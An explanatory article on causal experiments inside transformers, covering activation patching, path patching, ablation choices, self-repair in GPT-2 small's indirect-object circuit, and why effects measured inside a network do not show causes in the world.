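# Causal experiments inside transformers and what they show about the model and the world

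## What is a causal experiment inside a transformer?

In a causal experiment inside a transformer, researchers change some of the numbers that the network computes between its input and its output, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and measure the effect on the output. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's language models, and scientists also train them on other kinds of data, such as data on proteins and cells. The experiments are part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their answers. They show cause and effect within a computer program, which doesn't by itself establish anything about the world outside it.

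Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, altered one small part of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, so that it would complete sentences as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. They then gave the altered model prompts quite unlike the sentence used to make the edit. It completed "You can get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower by" with a train journey from Berlin's main station to Rome, lasting about 5 hours and 50 minutes (real trains take much longer). It completed a sentence about what is across from the tower with the Vatican, and placed the Colosseum a few blocks away.

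The edit provides evidence about GPT-J, since a change in one place carried over into travel directions and sightseeing advice. It provides no evidence about where the tower actually is. In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues copied an internal vector from a model's run on a sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe into its run on a sentence about Shaquille O'Neal. The predicted sport changed from basketball to soccer, which is again evidence about the model and not about O'Neal's career.

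Readers can more easily mistake a result about the model for one about the world when they don't already know the answer. Suppose a transformer has learned to predict the activity of genes in human cells. Researchers find an internal value that seems to track gene A, set it to zero, and see the prediction for gene B fall. This experiment has the same form as the one on O'Neal, so it doesn't establish that gene A switches on gene B, but here readers lack the independent knowledge that would keep them from concluding that it does.

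### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prompt and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original one and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum as a residual stream. Every token position has its own stream.

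Information passes between positions through attention heads, several of which work side by side in each layer. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including $i$, takes the weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds it to stream $i$. In "The capital of France is", the stream at "is" can pick up something about France only in this way. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) follows. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix, separately at each position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps in roughly this form:

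$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{Attn}^h(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from these.

Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt, and they change with every prompt. Weights are the entries of the network's matrices, which stay the same from prompt to prompt once training ends. The Eiffel Tower edit changed weights in a single MLP layer. The O'Neal experiment used the more common kind of intervention, changing activations for one run only.

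In those formulas, each head and each MLP layer only adds a term to a running sum, so researchers can remove or replace one component's term without rebuilding anything else. Ferrando and colleagues show that the logits are also a sum with one term per component, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. A component's term in that sum captures only its direct effect. Later layers compute their own terms from a stream that the component has already altered, so changing one head usually changes much of what comes after it.

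### Structural causal models and the do-operator

"Causal" here has the exact meaning given to it by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of others. For example, air pressure determines both where a barometer's needle points and whether it rains. The needle therefore predicts rain quite well, but pushing it to "storm" by hand doesn't cause rain, because the equation for rain doesn't include the needle's position.

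Pearl's do-operator is the notation for pushing the needle. The expression do(needle = storm) replaces the needle's equation with the chosen value and keeps every other equation. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the same step as removing the arrows into the variable, in a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, interventions also provide a test for causation: X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probabilities, while everything else stays fixed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies this account to language models.

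A neural network fits this scheme without any forcing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a network with three steps. The first turns the input X into an activation, $H_1 = f_1(X)$. The second computes another activation from that one, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, and the third produces the output, $Y = f_3(H_2)$. Under the intervention do($H_2 = h$) the equations become

$$H_1 = f_1(X), \qquad H_2 = h, \qquad Y = f_3(h)$$

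The input, $H_1$ and the functions $f_1$ and $f_3$ are unchanged. The function $f_2$ is no longer used, and Y can change only because $f_3$ now receives $h$.

Suppose $f_1$ doubles its input, $f_2$ adds one and $f_3$ triples. An input of 2 gives $H_1 = 4$, $H_2 = 5$ and an output of 15. If we then set $H_2$ to 11, the output becomes 33, while $H_1$ remains 4 and the input remains 2. Someone who observed $H_2 = 11$ in an ordinary run could infer that $H_1$ was 10 and the input was 5. That inference fails after an intervention, because the 11 came from the experimenter. Ordinary probability notation cannot distinguish observing $H_2 = 11$ from setting $H_2$ to 11, so Pearl added an operator to it.

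*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a hard intervention as replacing a variable's equation with a constant. A soft intervention replaces it with a different function, such as a simpler formula for the same group of units. In the three-step chain, fixing $H_2$ means that the input no longer affects the output. In real transformers, researchers usually set only one head's output, or the stream at one position, so the other streams still carry information from the prompt. They often take the value $h$ from a run on another prompt instead of making it up, as in the Rapinoe and O'Neal example. This is called activation patching.

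### Why a network suits such experiments

An experimenter can run the same prompt through a network twice, once with the intervention and once without. The input and all but one of the equations are identical, so any difference in the output comes from the intervention. A doctor can't observe how a patient given a drug would have fared that day without it, so medical trials compare groups and assign people to them at random, in the hope that nothing else important differs. In a network, a hidden common cause, like the air pressure that moves a barometer's needle and brings rain, can't explain the difference, because researchers have the complete list of causes. They can also set any activation to any value, including values no prompt would produce. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure or manipulate nearly as precisely.

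Randomness is the only complication, and it is minor. Language models usually pick the next token at random, according to the probabilities they compute. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) separates computing these probabilities from drawing the token, and only the draw is random. Setting the "temperature", which controls how random the draw is, to zero makes the model at least approximately deterministic. Experiments that compare logits avoid this randomness because logits are computed before the draw.

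Researchers have every equation in a transformer but still need experiments to understand it, which a post from the Stanford AI Lab calls "something of a paradox". Someone can follow every multiplication in a network and still be unable to tell whether it will handle an unfamiliar kind of input. People want a much shorter description that uses terms they understand and is true of the full computation.

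The post's example is a small network that adds three numbers. It might add the first two and store their sum in a hidden unit. To test this, we run the network on 4, 5 and 6, where the partial sum would be 9, and copy the unit's value into a run on 1, 3 and 5. If the guess is right, the output should change from 9 to 14, the copied 9 plus the remaining 5. An output of 14 would support the guess, but only weakly, because we tested one pair of inputs. The experiment takes three runs, and nobody could have got this answer by inspecting the weights of a large model.

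### Reading an activation and setting one

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly relied on probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. Millière and Buckner point out that this doesn't show that the network uses the information. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it.

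The three-step network shows the same thing if we add a variable, $K = 5X$, that feeds into nothing. Across inputs, K and the output Y always rise together because X drives both, so a probe on K will predict Y without error. But do($K = 0$) leaves Y unchanged, because the network doesn't use K to compute Y.

The same problem is less obvious in large models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. Suppose a probe on one layer predicts refusals accurately. That layer may help to produce them, or it may have no effect on them, if an earlier layer holds something else that affects both its activations and the refusal. Researchers can distinguish these cases by replacing the layer's activations and measuring whether the refusal rate changes. If it does, the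 layer affects refusal under the conditions of the test. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would survive a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which a probe found a direction in activation space with high accuracy, but pushing activations along that direction did not reliably change behaviour.

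### Levels of question and kinds of claim

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions about association are about which things occur together, such as whether certain activations correlate with refusal. Questions about intervention are about what happens, over some set of prompts, when an experimenter changes the activations. Counterfactual questions are about a single case that has already happened, such as whether a model that complied with a harmful request would have refused if a particular activation had been different. Answers at one level do not, in general, determine the answers at the next. This result is known as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, and *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) states it formally.

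In a deterministic network, an experimenter can check a counterfactual claim about a named activation by rerunning the same prompt with that activation set to the counterfactual value. Beckers makes a similar point about prompts: everyone agrees that, at temperature zero, running the model on a different prompt shows what it would have produced. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for these cases. Their pessimism is better founded for counterfactuals in human terms, such as "Would the model have refused if it had classed the request as dangerous?" That question doesn't specify an activation, so the experimenter has nothing to set until somebody shows which activations amount to classing a request as dangerous.

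Because an activation is different from what it stands for, we should ask whether a finding is about the model's computation, its representations or the world. In the gene example, "setting this activation to zero lowers the model's prediction for gene B" is a claim about the computation, because it describes the effect of one internal state in this network. Anyone with the weights can check it by running the network again. "This activation stands for the activity of gene A" is a claim about representation, because it ties the internal state to something outside the network. "In living cells, gene A raises the activity of gene B" is a claim about the world, and the obvious way to test it is to silence gene A in some cells and measure the activity of gene B.

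Papers often blur these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half can be read as stronger, on Pearl's scale, than their methods support. They scored the wording of the claims by assigning verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels of the scale, and they blame the field's young vocabulary rather than bad results. Their count doesn't cover claims about the world outside the network. A sentence like "the model has learned that gene A regulates gene B" can be read as a claim about the model's computation, about its representations and about cells, when the researchers have measured only the computation.

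## What does activation patching measure?

Activation patching measures how much a model's output changes when researchers replace one component's activation with that component's activation from another run. The result also depends on which pair of prompts they use, which direction they copy in, and how they score the output, so two careful groups can patch the same attention head and reach different conclusions about it.

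Much of what researchers know about the method comes from one small task, indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still test new methods on it because they can compare their results with the circuit published in that paper.

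### One experiment, step by step

GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences for this task. The logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's (here "Mary" minus "John"), averaged 3.56.

To find out which heads produce this difference, we need a second prompt that is nearly identical but has the opposite answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives one, since Mary now hands over the drink and the sentence should end in "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use this swap and describe three runs:

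1. In the clean run, the network processes the original prompt, and we save every head's output.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the changed prompt, and we record the logits.
3. In the patched run, it processes the changed prompt again, but we overwrite one head's output with the saved one. Everything after that head computes as usual.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

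$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0 - (-3.5)}{3.5 - (-3.5)} = 0.5$$

An effect of 0 means the patch left the behaviour unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The effect can fall below 0 if the patch pushes the output further towards "John", or rise slightly above 1. The effects of different heads need not add up to 1, so an effect of 0.5 doesn't mean the head is responsible for half of the behaviour.

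### How path patching traced the circuit

Ordinary patching shows that a head matters but not which path its effect takes, because the copied output can alter every later layer. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which tests the connection from one "sender" head to one "receiver", either the final logits or one of the inputs to a later head.

They first ran the network on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, saving every head's output. Then they reran the original sentence with the sender's output taken from the three-name version and every other head frozen at its original output. They recorded the value the receiver would have taken in this run. Finally, they ran the original sentence again, set only the receiver to that value, and let everything after it recompute. Any change in the logit difference must have come through the chosen connection,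 because the other heads were frozen when the sender's change reached the receiver.

Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the logit difference. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name and copied whatever name they attended to. The next receivers were the queries of these three heads, meaning the vectors that determine where each head attends. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 turned out to affect them, by lowering the attention to "John". Two more steps back led to heads that detect the repetition of "John". The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero):

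| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repetition by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
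| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying once the Name Movers are gone |

With every other head ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

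### Total, direct and indirect effects

The reasoning behind patching is older than the indirect-object work and comes from mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to gender bias in language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin has in the drug example.

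One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised "he" to 31.5% and lowered "she" to 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of the change is the proportional increase in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

Two further experiments show how much of this effect passes through a chosen component. The direct effect comes from changing the prompt to "man" while holding the component at its "nurse" value. The indirect effect comes from keeping the prompt at "nurse" while giving the component its "man" value. This second experiment is activation patching with the "man" prompt as the donor (the prompt that supplies the copied activation). *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) accordingly treats the result of a patching experiment as an indirect effect.

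Direct and indirect effects needn't add up to the total effect. Suppose the output is the product of an input $x$ and a mediator $m$, and $m$ normally equals $x$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 then raises the output from 0 to 1. But the output stays at 0 if we raise only $x$ or only $m$, so the direct and indirect effects are both 0 although the total effect is 1. Vig and colleagues found that the sum of the two effects came close to the total in their models, which surprised them because the networks are non-linear. They also found that the bias effect was concentrated. On one set of sentences, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

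The word "direct" has two meanings here, which causes some confusion. Vig and colleagues call an effect direct if it goes from the prompt to the output by any route that avoids the chosen component. Wang and colleagues use the word for a head's influence that reaches the logits without passing through other heads. In this second sense, the S-Inhibition heads have little direct effect because they work through the Name Movers, yet patching them changes the answer completely.

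### Choosing the donor, the ablation and the score

Activation patching finds components that respond to the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can locate components that respond to which politician is named. It will miss components that make the answer a country, because both prompts have a country as the answer.

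The S-Inhibition heads show how much this matters. Wang and colleagues ran the original sentences and replaced the outputs of these four heads with outputs from six different sets of donor sentences. The donors varied the identity of the repeated name and whether its first occurrence came in the original position. The logit difference came out as follows:

| Repeated name in the donor | Original position | Inverted position |
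|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A researcher who used only donors with random names in the original positions would see the logit difference fall by about a third and might conclude that these heads play a secondary role. With the last set of donors, the model's answer flips almost completely. The heads carry one signal about which name is repeated and a stronger one about where it first occurred. If $T$ is the name signal (1, 0 or −1 down the rows) and $P$ is the position signal (1 or −1), the logit difference is roughly $2.31P + 0.99T$.

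The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another name. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads produced a normalised effect of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. They suspect that noise puts the network into states unlike any that occurred in training, so that later heads stop working normally. The Name Movers' attention supports this explanation. On clean prompts they put a weight of 0.58 on the correct name, but under noise they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. In factual recall, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks swaps gave the sharper peak.

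Even with swaps, the result depends on which words are replaced. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they detected only one of the three Name Movers. Corrupting the two names in the opening clause revealed all three under almost every variant of the method.

Ablation needs no second prompt, but researchers have to decide what to replace the component's output with. Zero is usually not a neutral choice, because later layers may depend on the component's average output. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages over the three-name sentences. These averages preserve the information that a head is outputting a name but not which name it is. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports other researchers' argument that zeros and averages both take a network too far from the activations that real prompts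 produce.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all these choices on one scale. It pairs a true statement with a false one and assigns a dose of +1 to the component's normal value on the true statement and −1 to its normal value on the false one. At a dose of 0, halfway between them, the component carries no information about which statement the model is reading. If the two values are 4 and −2, a dose of 0 corresponds to a value of 1. Setting the component to zero gives a dose of about −0.33, so the "removed" component weakly signals "false". With another pair of statements, setting it to zero would give a different dose.

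Researchers also have to choose how to measure a patch's effect. Zhang and Nanda show that probability can miss a head that works against the right answer. In their corrupted runs the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean, which in this case meant −0.027 or lower. The Negative Name Mover 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so probability missed it, but the logit difference (the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's) detected it easily. The logit difference can also mislead. The corrupted run favours the wrong name, "John", so a patch that damages the network can lower the logit for "John" and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most but advise checking the two logits separately.

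### Restoring a component and removing it

The three runs above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. In noising, they instead put a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why the two methods are not symmetric.

Suppose components A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and both feed into a component C that determines the output. If C acts as an AND gate, it turns on only when A and B are both on, whereas an OR gate needs only one of them.

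| Gate | Restore A in the corrupted run | Remove A from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | C stays off, because B is off | C turns off |
| OR | C turns on | C stays on, because B is on |

Restoring components one at a time misses both inputs to an AND gate, and removing them one at a time misses both inputs to an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes an automated search that restores components in turn and leaves each one restored if this has no effect. At an AND gate, restoring the first input changes nothing, so the search discards it as irrelevant but leaves it restored. Restoring the second input then turns the gate on. The search reports only this second input, so its result depends on the order of testing.

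If restoring an activation brings the behaviour back, the activation is sufficient for it, given everything else in the corrupted run. If removing the activation breaks the behaviour, the activation is necessary, given everything else in the clean run. Neither result implies the other. Restoring a late component can bring back the whole behaviour without showing which earlier components caused it, because the saved activation already reflects the clean values of everything before it.

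### Backups and missed causes

Real networks contain something like OR gates. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all three Name Mover heads, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same redundancy with a somewhat different set-up. Removing the three Name Movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects, so ablating one head at a time and adding up the results would have underestimated the group's effect by almost half.

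This self-repair isn't limited to one circuit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found attention layers compensating for one another in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that the rest learns to work without them. This counts against Wang and colleagues' guess that self-repair came from dropout. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70%, which leaves a reduced but visible effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding from whole layers to single heads and to ordinary training text, and described it as imperfect and noisy.

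Heads that suppress the answer are part of the explanation. The Negative Name Movers lower the logit of the name that the Name Movers promote. Removing the Name Movers leaves less to suppress, so the suppression weakens and the logit difference partly recovers. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this circuit.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the signal and oppose it less as it weakens, in proportion to the loss, rather than from backup components switching on. A single ablation can't distinguish these explanations because it tests only one size of intervention, so they varied the size. In four models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested responded almost linearly. So did seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach in the indirect-object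 circuit, and all seven opposed the signal.

The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in those components, but three of the ten heads didn't fit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that backups respond simply to the heads they replace. In Pythia-410M, a small research model, removing a group of heads entirely made the selected backup heads contribute more. Cutting only the direct connections from that group to selected later heads did not have this effect, so the signal that increases the backups' contribution apparently takes other routes as well.

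Redundancy makes single ablations hard to interpret, whatever its mechanism. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in every measurement that tests one head at a time in the intact network. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once with the Name Movers present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network and 50% for guessing.

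Mueller traces the difficulty to the definition of causation that these experiments assume, in which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Philosophers have long known that this definition fails when several causes are each sufficient, a situation called overdetermination. If any one of them is removed, the effect still happens, so none of them counts as a cause.

A search that scores components only by their effect on the model's output will also miss any that affect an important later component without measurably changing the output. For comparison, suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived if it had never moved. Mueller found a case of this in Pythia-70M, where an existing circuit for continuing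 numbered lists included a component that promotes the next number, but no inputs that explained its activation. Mueller repeated the search with that component's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found earlier components that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. That is no trouble with 144 heads but becomes very expensive with the many neurons of a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the same calculation of gradients that training uses. If $M(a)$ is the score as a function of an activation $a$, and the patch would change the activation by $\delta$, then

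$$\text{true effect} = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \text{estimate} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, at its current slope. Suppose the score is $a^2$, where $a$ is the activation, and the patch raises $a$ from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at $a = 1$ is 2 and $a$ changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of this error comes from how the rest of the network reacts to a change in a component, rather than from the component's own non-linear function. The curvature of that function had almost no correlation with the curvature of the full network's response, which was 2 to 66 times as large. In GPT-2 small, exact patching ranked head 4.11, one of the Previous Token heads in the circuit, seventh in importance. Attribution patching underestimated its effect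 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

Their correction adds half the curvature along the direction of the patch, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. In the example with $a^2$, this adds the missing 4. For the five most important components on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a single correction cut the average error from 18% to 12% of the range of true effects, and correcting in five small steps cut it to 3%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, where the patches are larger, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%. Errors on factual recall stayed above 30% in every model tested, even after correction. The estimates are still useful for drawing up a shortlist of heads, but researchers should confirm those heads by exact patching, and the shortlist may leave out heads whose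 effects were underestimated.

### Patching one site or two

Suppose exact patching shows that a head raises the logit difference by 0.5. Researchers who describe a circuit tend to reuse that number as if the head would still add 0.5 after an earlier head had changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that replacing one component's output at a time generally can't test this assumption.

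Let $a$ and $b$ be numbers that summarise the outputs of an earlier head A and a later head B. Suppose that B normally computes $b = ma + c$, and that $a_0$ is A's clean value. If we patch A, B recomputes, so $b - ma - c$ is zero. If we patch B, A keeps its clean value, so $a - a_0$ is zero. The product

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is therefore zero in every state that single-site patching can reach. We can add any multiple of it to a proposed mechanism without changing a single prediction about those experiments.

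Suppose heads A and B output $a$ and $b$, where $b = 2a + 1$ and the clean values are $a_0 = 1$ and $b_0 = 3$. Under one proposed mechanism, the model's output is $a + b$. A rival mechanism adds the term $(a-1)(b-2a-1)$ to that sum. If we patch A to 2, B recomputes to 5, and both mechanisms predict 7. If we patch only B, setting it to 7, both predict 8. We can distinguish them only by setting both heads at once. With $a = 2$ and $b = 7$, the first predicts 9 and the rival predicts 11.

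The number of such hidden terms grows with the number of sites. With two sites, a polynomial of degree up to three has 10 coefficients, and single-site patching over straight-line connections can determine at most 7 of them. The other 3 are the 30.0% that Kadu and colleagues report. With five sites, 40 of the 56 coefficients (71.4%) remain undetermined. These figures assume straight-line connections. If the connection is a normalisation step, the simplest hidden term has degree five, and for the softmax connections that Kadu and colleagues analysed, no polynomial term is hidden.

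Connections in trained networks are never so exact, and B's scatter around the line makes the extra term slightly visible. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two newer models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Patching a single site always gave some information about the term, but in 171 runs the term's mean square was more than ten times as large when they patched both sites together. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and many of the runs share prompts.

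A hidden interaction could be there without being large, so they also measured it directly on the indirect-object circuit. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when an S-Inhibition head has output $u$ and a Name Mover has output $v$, with 0 standing for the clean output. The test combines four readings:

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

$T$ is zero if changing the Name Mover has the same effect whether or not the S-Inhibition head has changed. It is 9 − 5 − 8 + 4 = 0 for the first mechanism above and 11 − 3 − 8 + 4 = 4 for the second. Single-site patching generally doesn't provide the first two readings in each sum. In particular, to measure $Y(u,0)$, the experimenter must hold the Name Mover at its clean output when it would otherwise recompute.

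In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size (a root mean square over the tested states). Single states could differ more, and the largest departure in a run had a median of 17.4%. Kadu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts, and the results for all eight sentence templates met the size limits they had registered in advance. They couldn't determine whether the interaction is larger here than between heads with no known role in the task, because most of those control measurements were too close to numerical noise, so they still call the result exploratory. They also tried to predict $T$ from single-site data with a fitted cubic formula, but its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

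For these heads, adding up effects from separate experiments is a fair approximation if the experimenter fixes both outputs. But S-Inhibition heads act mostly by changing where the Name Movers attend, which changes what the Name Movers output. The four-point test doesn't measure this effect because it fixes the Name Mover's output.

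## Why does an effect inside the network not show an effect in the world?

Even a complete and correct account of how a network computes its predictions would not show what causes what in the world. The network depends on the world only through its training data, and two worlds with different causes can produce the same data. Training then produces the same networks in both worlds, and experiments on them give the same results, so the results can't show which world we live in.

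### Two worlds with the same data

More people drown on days when shops sell more ice cream, but ice cream doesn't cause drowning. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use this old example to distinguish a feature's effect on a model's prediction from its effect in reality. Working through the example with numbers shows why measuring the effect on the prediction can't establish the effect in reality.

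Let $I$ stand for ice-cream sales and $D$ for drownings, both measured as departures from their averages. In World 1, heat $H$ raises both, and sales have no effect on drownings:

$$I = H + e_1, \qquad D = H + e_2$$

Heat and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. In World 2, ice cream really is dangerous. Sales are normally distributed with variance 2, and

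$$D = 0.5\,I + e$$

where the noise $e$ is normal, independent of sales and has variance 1.5.

In World 1, sales and drownings each have variance 1 + 1 = 2. Their covariance is 1, the variance of heat, because heat is all they share. In World 2, drownings have variance 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2, and their covariance with sales is 0.5 × 2 = 1. For normal variables with an average of zero, the two variances and the covariance determine the whole distribution. So no one could tell from records of sales and drownings alone which world they came from, however many days the records covered.

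Suppose we train a network to predict drownings from sales. The best prediction is the covariance divided by the variance of sales, times sales, which is $0.5\,I$ in both worlds. We then find the internal value that carries the sales figure and raise it by 1:

| Intervention | Result in World 1 | Result in World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the internal value for sales by 1 | Predicted drownings rise by 0.5 | Predicted drownings rise by 0.5 |
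| Raise sales themselves by 1 | Drownings don't change | Drownings rise by 0.5 |

The experiment on the network correctly measures how it gets from sales to a prediction, and the network correctly predicts 0.5 more drownings on a day when sales happen to be higher by 1. But someone deciding whether to ban ice cream needs the second row of the table, and can't work it out from the first row, which is the same in both worlds.

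The gene example from the start has the same structure. If gene A switches on gene B, their activities rise and fall together. The same may happen if an unmeasured third gene switches on both. In either case, setting the network's internal value for gene A to zero lowers the prediction for gene B.

### The argument in general

The argument doesn't depend on the network being this simple. It has four steps:

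1. Training takes in data, an architecture and some randomness, such as the starting weights, and it produces a network. The world affects the result only through the data.
2. If two worlds have the same data distribution, any given network is equally likely to come out of training in either. Two actual networks may differ, but only as two training runs in one world would.
3. An experiment takes in a network and some prompts and produces a result. Any given result is therefore equally likely in either world.
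4. A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis.

For a result $r$ and worlds $W_1$ and $W_2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(W_1 \mid r)}{P(W_2 \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid W_1)}{P(r \mid W_2)} \times \frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_2)} = \frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_2)}$$

The experiment does not change the odds of which world the researchers are in, whether it uses patching, ablation, probing or any future method. This assumes that they choose the architecture and prompts without already knowing which world it is, since otherwise that knowledge would influence the results through their choices.

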